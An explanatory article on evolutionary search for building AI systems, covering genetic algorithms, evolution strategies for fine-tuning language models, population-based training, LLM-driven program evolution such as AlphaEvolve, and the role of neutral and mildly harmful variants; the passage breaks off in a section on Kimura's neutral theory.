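# Evolutionary search for building AI, and the value of keeping neutral and mildly harmful variants

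## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that make varied copies of existing solutions, score them, and copy some of them again, repeating this for many rounds. The idea comes from Darwin's account of natural selection. These methods are attractive because designers only need a way to score solutions and don't have to know how to construct a good one. People have used them to draw up university timetables and crew rosters, and AI researchers apply them to neural network weights, computer programs and software agents.

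An old question in evolutionary search is whether to keep variants that score no better than the original. Although the aim is to improve, some researchers think a search does better in the long run if it keeps variants that bring no gain, or even some that lower the score. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the problem and on the rules of the search.

### The loop

*Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer's introduction to the field, describes the basic procedure. The program starts with a set of candidates, called a population, which it usually generates at random, and scores each one. It picks some candidates as parents, makes changed copies of them, scores the copies, and replaces older candidates with some of the copies. It repeats these steps until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

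The changes come from mutation, which randomly alters one candidate, usually slightly, and crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Either way, the resulting variant inherits most of what its parents had, which distinguishes evolutionary search from guessing. Eiben and Schoenauer note that if mutations are too large, the process becomes a random walk, because variants lose the features that earlier selection kept.

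Selection can act when the algorithm chooses parents and when it chooses which candidates stay in the population. The same candidate may be chosen as a parent many times, but removal from the population is permanent. Neither choice has to strictly favor the best candidates. In many versions, weak candidates can still become parents, with a lower probability.

Scoring candidates takes up 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, according to Eiben and Schoenauer. Storing a weak candidate therefore uses almost no computation, but breeding from it uses more, because each copy takes up an evaluation that could have gone to a copy of a strong one.

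For most of the field's history, mutations were blind edits, such as flipping a bit or adding a small random number. In the newer systems that *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a language model takes the parents as input and generates the offspring, and the rest of the loop is unchanged.

### One generation by hand

This example of one turn of the loop uses numbers from the textbook author David Goldberg, as given in a high-school handout, TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*. The task is to find the whole number x between 0 and 31 that makes x² as large as possible. Each candidate is a string of five bits, read as a binary number. The answer is obviously 31, or 11111, but the program is guided only by the candidates' scores.

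| String | x | Score (x²) | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

The four scores add up to 1,170. The program now spins an imaginary roulette wheel four times. Each string has a slice of the wheel in proportion to its score. In this run, 11000 came up twice and 01000 did not come up at all.

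The next step is crossover. Suppose the program pairs 01101 with one copy of 11000 and swaps their last bits, which gives 01100 and 11001. It pairs the other copy of 11000 with 10011 and swaps everything after the second bit, which gives 11011 and 10000. The new strings stand for 12, 25, 27 and 16. The average score rises from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best score from 576 to 729.

Mutation would probably do nothing in this round. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives 0.001 per bit as a typical rate, which for a population of twenty bits means about one flip every fifty generations. But a single flip can matter a lot. Flipping the third bit of 11011 would produce 11111, the answer, while flipping the first bit would produce 01011 and lower the score from 729 to 121.

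The outcome depended partly on luck. The best string, 11000, had just under half of the wheel, so each spin had a 51% chance of missing it, and all four spins would miss it about one time in fifteen. The program would then have lost its best candidate by chance. Biologists use the term genetic drift for changes in a population's make-up that come from chance in which members get copied. Drift is weaker in larger populations, as *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* explains. With ten copies of each string and forty spins, the chance of losing every copy of 11000 would be almost zero.

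Designers can avoid such accidents with elitist selection, a rule that never replaces a candidate with a worse one, so the best score never falls. The rule would have no drawback on the x² problem, where every flip from 0 to 1 raises the score and no string short of 11111 is a dead end, but most problems do have dead ends.

### Genotype, phenotype and fitness landscape

In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot has to cross a maze in at most 100 moves. Each move is encoded as two bits (10 is forward, 11 is right, 01 is left, 00 is backward), so a full set of instructions is 200 bits long. This string of bits is the genotype, the encoding that the program mutates. The robot's path is the phenotype, the behaviour that the genotype produces. Fitness is the number that determines how likely a candidate is to be copied, and here it depends on how close the robot ends up to the exit.

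Mutation changes the genotype, but selection depends only on the phenotype, and equally small mutations can affect the phenotype very differently. A flip in the first move may send the robot down a different corridor. A flip in the last move shifts its final position by about a step. If walls block the robot both ahead and to the right, a flip that turns "forward" into "right" changes the genotype but not the path.

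A fitness landscape is a space of all possible genotypes, in which neighbours are one mutation apart and each genotype's height is its fitness. The biologist Sewall Wright made the idea famous with a 1932 paper written to explain his mathematical theory in plain terms. Gavrilets's *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* describes how Wright used simple models in that paper to show mutation, selection, migration and genetic drift acting together on a population.

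A search on such a landscape can reach a local optimum, a genotype that scores higher than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Suppose the designers score the maze robot by its straight-line distance to the exit, and it has learned a path into a dead end right behind the exit wall. The robot scores very well there, and every small change to its path takes it further from the exit, but it can only get out of the maze by backing up and going round. The stretch of lower scores between the dead end and the better path is a fitness valley.

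However, the picture of hills and valleys can mislead, because it doesn't show how often a real search gets trapped. A hiker has only a few directions to choose from, but a string of 200 bits has 200 neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and the search is stuck only if all of them are worse. With that many neighbours, it is quite possible that at least one is as good or better. Biologists have found large connected sets of genotypes with equal fitness, which they call neutral networks.

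### Kinds of mutation

Mutations are classified by their effect on fitness. A beneficial mutation makes a variant fitter than its parent, a neutral one leaves fitness unchanged, and a harmful one lowers it. A lethal mutation produces a variant that cannot be copied, such as a virus that cannot reproduce or a program that no longer runs.

"Harmful", which biologists usually call "deleterious", means only that a variant has a lower measured score, not that it is dangerous. For example, a harmful variant of a coding agent may pass 41 tests where its parent passed 43. A variant with a higher score may be less safe than its parent, since the score is often a proxy for what the designers want.

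*Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* measures how common each class of mutation is in the dengue virus. The researchers estimated the fitness of each mutation with a margin of error, on a scale where 0 is lethal and 1 is neutral. They counted a nonlethal mutation as harmful if the whole margin lay below 1, and as beneficial if the whole margin lay above 1. Between 8 and 12% of mutations were lethal, 25 to 28% were harmful, and only 0.5 to 1.5% were beneficial. They could not distinguish the rest, around six in ten, from neutral.

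Other organisms show a similar pattern. In older experiments, biologists relaxed natural selection on fruit flies, bacteria and yeast and let mutations accumulate, and fitness declined. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* summarizes the resulting view that most new mutations are neutral or harmful and beneficial ones are rare. The shares of beneficial, neutral and harmful changes will differ in a computer search, since they depend on the encoding and on what makes the changes. But if they were close to those in the dengue virus, a rule that accepted only improvements would discard about 99 of every 100 variants.

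The line between neutral and harmful is also blurrier than the definitions suggest. Motoo Kimura proposed in the 1960s that most of the genetic differences within and between species are neutral, so that mutation and drift decide how common each one becomes; *Molecular Population Genetics* tells the history. Tomoko Ohta then extended the theory to mutations with very small effects. Write s for the selection coefficient, the relative advantage or disadvantage that a mutation brings, and Nₑ for the effective population size, which measures how strongly drift acts and is usually much smaller than the head count. A mutation behaves as if it were neutral when

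|s| < 1/Nₑ

as *The Case for Junk DNA* states the condition. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* draws the boundaries a little differently. Selection decides the outcome when the product of Nₑ and |s| is far above 10, drift decides it when the product is far below 1, and in between both have a say. Ohta's "nearly neutral" mutations are the ones with s close to 1/Nₑ.

Suppose a mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by a tenth of a percent, so that s is −0.001. In an effective population of 100, the product of population size and |s| is 0.1, and the mutation spreads or disappears by chance. In an effective population of 100,000, the product is 100, and selection removes the mutation. Whether a mutation is "nearly neutral" therefore depends on the effective population size as well as the mutation's effect on fitness.

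Computer searches often have small populations, and many also have noisy scores. If an agent that solves about half of its tasks is tested on 100 of them, its score will typically vary by about five percentage points from luck alone. A variant that is truly one point worse than its parent will therefore often score higher. Even a search with a strict selection rule keeps some harmful variants without identifying them as harmful.

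### The main families

Alan Turing wrote of "genetic or evolutionary search" in 1948, and by 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann had run computer experiments on optimization by evolution, according to the short history in *Intelligent Computing* (2022). Today's methods descend from the work of a few separate groups.

- **Genetic algorithms**, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan from the 1960s on, classically evolve strings of bits and rely heavily on crossover.
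- **Evolution strategies**, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented in Germany in the 1960s, evolve lists of real numbers by adding random noise, and often evolve the size of the noise as well.
- **Genetic programming**, which John Koza promoted in the early 1990s, evolves computer programs, usually in the form of trees whose branches crossover can swap.
- **Neuroevolution**, which took shape in the late 1980s, evolves neural networks: their connection weights and sometimes their wiring.

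Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming, another method from the 1960s, was first used to evolve simple state machines. The early schools had little contact with each other for about fifteen years. They disagreed about crossover, which Holland's followers considered essential and the others did not use. Eiben and Schoenauer report that most people now think its usefulness depends on the problem.

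The schools also have different rules for handling worse candidates, and this is especially clear in evolution strategies. In the "plus" version, parents and offspring compete for the same places, so the best score never falls. The "comma" version discards every parent and replaces them with the best of the offspring, even if all of the offspring are worse.

### A four-bit example

A landscape of sixteen strings is enough to show what is at stake. The scores here are made up for the purpose.

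| String | Score |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 9 |
| 1100 | 5 |
| 1110 | 5 |
| 1101 | 4 |
| 1000 | 2 |
| 0100 | 2 |
| 0000 | 1 |
| the other nine | 0 |

The search holds one string at a time, starting from 0000. At each step it flips one bit at random, scores the new string, and keeps either the new string or the old one based on that score.

Suppose the search moves only when the score improves. It goes from 0000 to 1000 or 0100, and from either of those to 1100, which scores 5. It stops there permanently because the neighbours of 1100 score 5, 4, 2 and 2, none of which is an improvement. The highest-scoring string, 1111, is two flips away.

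If the search also accepts equal scores, it can move from 1100 to 1110, which also scores 5 and is one flip from 1111. It may return to 1100 a few times first, but on average it takes 12 tries to get from 1100 to 1111. If it also accepts a loss of one point, it can go through 1101 as well, and the average drops to 8.

If 1110 scored 0 instead of 5, there would be no route through equal scores. A search that accepted equal scores would be as stuck as the strict one, and only the search that accepted a small loss would reach a higher score, again in 12 tries on average. Neutral and harmful variants can therefore both serve as stepping stones, which are candidates that are not the goal but put a later improvement within reach. However, evidence that one kind helps is not evidence that the other does.

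This example was chosen to favour tolerance. The strict search gets stuck only because it flips one bit at a time. If each bit flipped independently with a one in four chance, the strict search would eventually flip the last two bits together and jump from 1100 to 1111. This would take about 28 tries on average, which is slower than the tolerant search. Too much tolerance can also be a problem. A search that accepted a loss of four points would reach 1111, but would then have a one in four chance of stepping back to 1110.

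*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) studies longer strings of the same kind, on a landscape where all strings within k flips of the optimum, except the optimum itself, have the same score. The one-bit search reaches the edge of this plateau quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n log n for strings of n bits. The scores then give it no direction. It accepts every change on the plateau and wanders until it happens to reach the optimum. If k is above 1, a search that accepted only improvements would stay at the first plateau string it reached.

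Whether it is better to accept equal scores depends on the problem. In *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2001), Jansen and Wegener compared two versions of a simple algorithm with one parent and one child. The versions differ only in whether a child can replace a parent that has the same score. On one function they constructed, the version that accepts ties finds the optimum in polynomial time, while the strict version needs exponential time, which for long strings is too long to finish in practice. On another function, the results are reversed.

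## What is evolved: weights, training settings, programs and agents

Bit strings are handy for examples, but AI researchers mostly evolve larger things: the weights of a neural network, the settings of a training run, and the source code of programs and agents. The loop is roughly the same for all of them, but they differ in how the search makes variants, how much compute it needs to score them, and what it does with those that score badly.

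### Weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers normally train networks by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would help or hurt, and the training program then nudges all the weights in the helpful direction. Evolution strategies find a helpful direction by trial instead. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version:

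1. Make N copies of the model and add a different vector of random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each noise vector by its copy's rescaled score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.
5. Discard the copies and start again from the new weights.

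Write θ for the weights, εₙ for the noise vector of copy n, Zₙ for its rescaled score and α for the step size. The update is then

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ εₙ

A model with two weights and four copies is enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers are invented.

| Copy | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2 | −1 |
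| 3 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1 |

Both copies with a higher first weight scored well and both with a lower one scored badly, so the average for that weight is +0.75. The results for the second weight are mixed, so its average is only +0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.075 and the second by 0.025.

The bad copies contributed half of the update here. Their noise enters the average with a minus sign, which pushes the weights the opposite way. The method therefore uses harmful variants as evidence, but it discards all the copies, good and bad. It isn't elitist, since the new weights replace the old ones even if they score worse.

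With an unlimited number of copies, the average would point along the gradient of a smoothed score, meaning the average score of all the noisy copies around θ. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build on this identity:

gradient of the smoothed score = (1/σ) · E[ε · f(θ + σε)]

Here f is the original score, σ is the size of the noise, and E is the average over all possible noise vectors. The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so f can be full of jumps, as it is when a maths answer is marked right or wrong.

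### Evolution strategies on large language models

For years hardly anyone tried this on large models, because random noise seemed a hopeless way to explore billions of dimensions. Earlier projects mostly stayed at a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues, mainly at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT, fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, using only 30 copies per step. They say earlier projects used populations of 10,000 or more, but Sarkar and colleagues report a maximum of 1,440 for the best known of them, OpenAI's 2017 project.

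The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the better-than-average answers more likely. GRPO relies on random variation in the answers, whereas evolution strategies randomly vary the weights.

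With the same number of scored examples, Qiu and colleagues' method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. It raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run on that model reached 32.5%.

Other groups have not found such a large lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, so their results on that task can be compared.

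| Model | Team | Evolution strategies | GRPO (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ between the teams far more than the evolutionary results do. Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from poor reinforcement learning runs, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of those runs separately and did not tune those of their evolutionary runs. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a third comparison, using a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, evolution strategies led on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods are probably about equally accurate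 on tasks of this type.

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ in their side effects. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept checking it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed flat. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies but rose slightly under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

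Evolution strategies also move the weights much further, about 90 times as far in the experiments of Hoy and colleagues and about 1,000 times in those of Abdi and colleagues, because each update is mostly noise. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the error this noise causes in the simple case where the score changes linearly with the weights. With N noise vectors and d weights, the squared length of the error is about d/N times that of the true gradient. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so with 30 noise vectors the error is roughly 750 times as long as the gradient.

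Training works anyway, because nearly all of that error points in directions that hardly affect the task. Hoy and colleagues show that the weights do a random walk in those directions. After T steps, the squared distance grows in proportion to

α² · d · T / N

This looks a lot like the genetic drift of nearly neutral mutations, which is also stronger in smaller populations. But a change that is neutral for Countdown can still harm general knowledge, which the score doesn't measure.

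Researchers disagree about whether the drift causes the forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, find that a small share of larger weight changes produces the gains on the task, and that the rest do very little. Other abilities mostly survived in their runs, and they attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. That explanation fits the results of Abdi and colleagues, who trained on 200 examples. Shorter training also helps. Hoy and colleagues saw earlier tasks suffer badly with 300 steps per task but not with 100, although the drop on MMLU happened with 100.

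Ba and colleagues also report that evolution strategies do better than GRPO when a model gets several tries at a problem. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on grade-school maths did worse than the original models at both 16 and 32 tries. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 tries, although GRPO gained more on the first try. GRPO seems to concentrate a model on the answers it already tends to give.

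### How many copies?

According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the population of 30 overturned a long-held belief that evolution strategies need thousands of copies. Some projects have managed with one. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace the conflicting advice largely to how people score the copies and rescale the scores. With only two copies and answers marked right or wrong, both copies will often get the same number right. Both rescaled scores are then zero, so the step changes nothing. A finer-grained score makes ties rare. Ba and colleagues add that larger models need fewer copies.

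Sarkar and colleagues went to the opposite extreme with a method called EGGROLL. Ordinary noise needs one random number for every weight in the model, and moving a separate set through the chip for each copy takes most of the time. EGGROLL makes the noise for an m-by-n matrix by multiplying two thin matrices with r columns each, which takes r(m + n) random numbers instead of mn. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 1, it needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The copies share the original weights, and EGGROLL scores them at up to 91% of the speed at which the model normally runs.

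This allowed a population of 1,048,576, which Sarkar and colleagues used to train a small language model from scratch. All its weights were 8-bit integers. The model's final prediction error was slightly lower than that of a similarly sized network trained by plain gradient descent with the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but its training used around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

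In fine-tuning, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. GRPO would have needed too much memory in that setting. The choice of model favoured EGGROLL, because the model was recurrent and recurrent models leave more memory free for extra copies. On ordinary Qwen models, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

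EGGROLL tests each noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi test it only once and compare the resulting copy's score with the average of all the other copies. In about 29 hours, their version made 523 updates to a 14-billion-weight model and reached 52.8% accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems, while EGGROLL made 200 updates and reached 44.7%. The gain came from taking more steps, and using the saved evaluations to test more copies per step brought almost no benefit. Kaya and Hashemi did not compare their method with reinforcement learning.

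### Training settings and merging recipes

Someone has to choose the settings of a training run before it starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). A bad choice can ruin the run, and the best value may change along the way. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets selection adjust the settings while the models train:

1. Train several models in parallel, each with its own settings.
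2. Every so often, score each model on questions set aside for the purpose.
3. Overwrite a model that is doing badly with a copy of a better one, including its settings.
4. Change the copied settings at random (the 2017 version multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value) and go on training.

In population-based training, models still learn by gradient descent or reinforcement learning, while evolution acts on the population of models being trained. A copied model inherits everything its parent has learned so far, unlike an animal's offspring. This method helped produce programs that played the video games Quake III at a human level and StarCraft II at grandmaster level.

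Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained a population of eight Qwen models together by reinforcement learning and compared it with eight independent runs that had the same starting model and computing budget. Each learner used four GPUs for 66 hours on three of the benchmarks and 90 hours on the fourth, so each group of eight used more than 2,000 GPU-hours per benchmark. The population had the higher average score on all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mixed reasoning, personal-assistant tasks and coding with everyday apps. When the team deliberately started the puzzle runs with poor settings, the independent runs lost their early gains but the population kept improving. The population needed random changes as well as copying of the better models to get the full benefit.

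Xu and colleagues are fairly slow to discard weak models. Only a model in the bottom quarter can be changed. If it trails the best model by a moderate margin, it keeps its weights and gets new settings, and it is replaced only if the gap is large. The replacement can also come from a stored earlier model if that one scored as well as the current best. Xu and colleagues avoid frequent replacement because it makes the population too uniform, and because scores on small validation sets are noisy, so a model that looks worse may not be. They also compare models after equal amounts of computing, so that a model doesn't look better just because it used more.

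Evolution can also search for good ways to merge models, which means combining the weights of existing models into a new one without further training. The genotype is the merging recipe, such as how much of each parent goes into each layer, and it contains far fewer numbers than the models have weights. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI evolved such recipes (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). In one case, they merged a Japanese model with models trained on English maths to produce a Japanese-language model with good maths skills.

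### Programs

Most random edits to source code produce code that doesn't run, but a language model trained on a great deal of code can make changes that a programmer might make. In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using a language model as the mutation operator, in a method called Evolution through Large Models (ELM). They trained a model on programmers' edits and used it to evolve Python programs that build walking robots in simulation. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a similar method, FunSearch, to evolve single functions, and found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins.

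AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole codebases. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, describes a loop of four parts:

1. A prompt sampler puts together a request that draws on programs from earlier rounds.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. The faster Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
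3. An automatic evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the scored programs, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which of them go into later prompts.

The rules of that database determine what happens to weak programs. FunSearch and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, both divide their databases into islands, which are separate populations. A program competes only on its own island, so it can survive even if it would lose to the best program overall. Without this separation, descendants of one early success could take over the whole database. OpenEvolve also lets good programs occasionally migrate between islands, and it uses MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type.

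Wan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *LoongFlow*, give an explicit rule for choosing parents in a system of this type. The chance of picking a program with score R is proportional to

exp(R/τ)

where τ is a "temperature". Take two programs that score 0.9 and 0.8. At τ = 0.1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent, and at τ = 0.02 it is about 150 times as likely. LoongFlow raises the temperature when the stored programs become too similar, which gives weaker ones a better chance. It also makes mutation less blind. One model call reads the plans and results of the parent's ancestors and writes a new plan, another writes the code, and a third records what went right or wrong for later generations. Wan and colleagues report up to 60% better efficiency than OpenEvolve and a similar system. Because they changed several things at once, the overall result can't show how much came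 from keeping weaker programs in play.

AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best in that setting, Volker Strassen's method from 1969, takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve evolved the optimization program that searched for multiplication methods, rather than the method itself, and reached the result after 15 mutations. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. In one improvement, it found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

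The practical results came mostly from Google's own systems. Google DeepMind reported that an evolved scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve, which itself uses Gemini models, also sped up one of the core operations in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

In December 2025 Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was using the system regularly in designing its AI chips. That update lists other uses:

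- A model for correcting DNA sequencing errors now leads to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
- A model for planning the flow of power in electricity grids finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.
- Google's Spanner database writes 20% less data for each request to store something.
- The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

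All of these have a score that a computer can calculate, and the method depends on that.

### Experiments between evaluations

In AlphaEvolve-style systems, the language model usually writes each new program in one go. It sees the parents and their scores but can't try anything out. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to let the model experiment first. Each island has a language model agent that edits a program, writes and runs its own test scripts, and submits the program for official scoring when it is ready. The agent can run up to ten experiments per submission. The control version differs only in that the agent can't run experiments.

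One task was packing items into bins as they arrived. Each test had 120 items of sizes 20 to 100 and bins that held 150, and the program could not move an item after placing it. The other task was choosing which waiting job a machine should do next in a workshop with ten machines, so that jobs finished with as little delay as possible. The agent could not see the official test cases and knew only how they were generated, so it had to create its own cases for experiments.

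The team ran every method five times with each of three language models. With all three, the agents that could experiment produced better programs on average than the control version and OpenEvolve, on both the hidden cases and new ones. They used 90 submissions per run, while OpenEvolve had up to 180. They also matched the final quality of the other two methods after far fewer official evaluations and at a comparable cost, although the cost advantage varied with the model and the budget. On twelve further problems, which involved recovering an equation from data, the agents found the correct form more often than the control version and the other systems.

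Because there was a control version, this is good evidence that the experiments themselves help. Peng and colleagues also cite an earlier equation-finding system that, with one model, solved 63.6% of its problems when it had a data-analysis tool and 35.7% when it didn't. The drops for two other models were smaller. The likely reason is that the agent can discard bad ideas before they use up an official evaluation, so many harmful variants never enter the population, and those that do have already been through some filtering.

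### Agents

An agent is a language model together with the code that gives it instructions, tools and memory and determines when to call it. That code is a program, so a search can evolve it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, evolves coding agents that modify their own code. Scoring an agent takes a lot of computation because the agent has to attempt a whole set of tasks.

In AgenticEvolve, the agents run the evolution but don't change themselves. In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent evolves a population of programs for a limited number of attempts, then reviews the record and decides whether to change its own methods. It can rewrite its rules for choosing parents and survivors, its tools, its memory and its instructions to its helpers. The official scoring method and the total number of attempts stay fixed, so the agent can't make its job easier by changing either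 one.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a search that keeps breeding from one high-scoring lineage while the gains shrink. Organon's agent could write a tool that shows how much effort each lineage has received and what it produced, then change the selection rule to favour neglected lineages. The agent can reverse changes that don't work. On ten programming-contest problems, Organon beat all the competing search systems, with an average score 20.5% higher than EvoX, which can revise only certain parts of its search. Ahmed and colleagues also observed the agent correcting and undoing some of its earlier changes. Organon evolves a population of programs but has only one agent, which changes over time.

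### When to use evolution, and what it costs

Evolution is most clearly useful when a problem has no gradient. Gradient descent can't work directly on programs, because code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Integer weights pose a similar problem, as do systems in which a neural network calls a calculator or a database. Evolution can handle all three because it needs only a score for each candidate.

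Delayed scores are another reason. In Countdown, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and gets a single score at the end, so reinforcement learning has to work out which words deserve credit. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they add random noise to the weights before the model starts writing, and the score applies to the whole set of weights. Averaging over many copies also smooths out a jagged or noisy score, but if the noise in the score is larger than the differences between the copies, the search needs more copies or longer tests.

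Another practical advantage is that computers working on different copies only have to exchange scores and the random seeds that generate the noise. They also don't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation requires.

Evolving weights takes many evaluations, because each one gives only a single score, while a good gradient, when available, gives information about every weight at once. The 180-fold gap in GPU-hours in EGGROLL's from-scratch training gives some idea of the difference, though evolution compares much better in fine-tuning. Even there, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often take substantial GPU-hours, so anyone with only a few GPUs faces long waits.

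| What evolves | Example | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, fine-tuning | Hoy and colleagues | 9,000 noisy copies (30 in each of 300 steps) |
| Weights, from scratch | Sarkar and colleagues | up to 1,048,576 noisy copies in every step |
| Training settings | Xu and colleagues | 8 models, each trained for 66 or 90 hours on 4 GPUs |
| Programs | Peng and colleagues | 90 programs |

The program search needs so few evaluations because a language model chooses each change with some care, but those choices require model calls. Peng and colleagues cite a system called Vesper, which got better results from a fixed amount of model output by reasoning more about fewer programs than by generating more programs.

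Tolerating weak variants also takes a larger share of a small search budget. In a search that will test only 90 programs, each attempt to improve on a weak parent uses more than 1% of the tests.

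## Neutral variants: when changes without effect help later search

Keeping neutral variants is the mildest way to tolerate changes that don't improve the score. A neutral variant scores the same as its parent, so a search can breed from it instead without losing any score or running extra tests. The variant might have different neighbours from its parent, and one of them could be better.

### What counts as neutral

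Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues (2011), in *The Road to VEGAS*, give exact definitions. Write f(s) for the fitness of a candidate s.

- A neighbour s′ of s is neutral if f(s′) = f(s).
- The neutral degree of s is the number of its neutral neighbours.
- A neutral network, or plateau, is a set of candidates with equal fitness in which neutral mutations lead from any member to any other.
- A portal is a member of the network that has at least one fitter neighbour.

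In the earlier four-bit example, 1100 and 1110 both scored 5 and formed a small neutral network, and 1110 was its portal.

These definitions require exactly equal fitness, so they leave out nearly neutral variants. Some researchers use a narrower definition and call a mutation neutral only if it leaves the phenotype unchanged. Two coding agents that each pass 43 tests have equal fitness, but they may pass different tests and behave quite differently.

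In a redundant encoding, several genotypes produce the same phenotype. Redundancy creates neutral mutations when those genotypes are neighbours, but this doesn't always help the search. Suppose a designer adds ten bits to each genotype and the program never reads them. Each phenotype now has 1,024 genotypes instead of one, all connected by neutral mutations, but the same improvements are possible from all of them. Harvey and Thompson called this "useless junk", according to *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms*, a survey of the field. They contrasted it with parts of a genotype that do nothing now but could do something if other parts changed.

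Biologists make a similar distinction. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) call a mutation unconditionally neutral if its effect is negligible in every environment and with every other set of genes. A conditionally neutral mutation has no effect in the genotype where it arose but may change the effects of later mutations, so only this kind can be a stepping stone.

### Kimura's theory and a recent challenge

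Kimura's neutral theory is mainly about substitutions, which are mutations that spread until every member of the population has them. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* explains that rival theories differ more on which mutations spread than on which ones occur. Kimura thought most substitutions were neutral, but he did not deny that natural selection produces adaptations.

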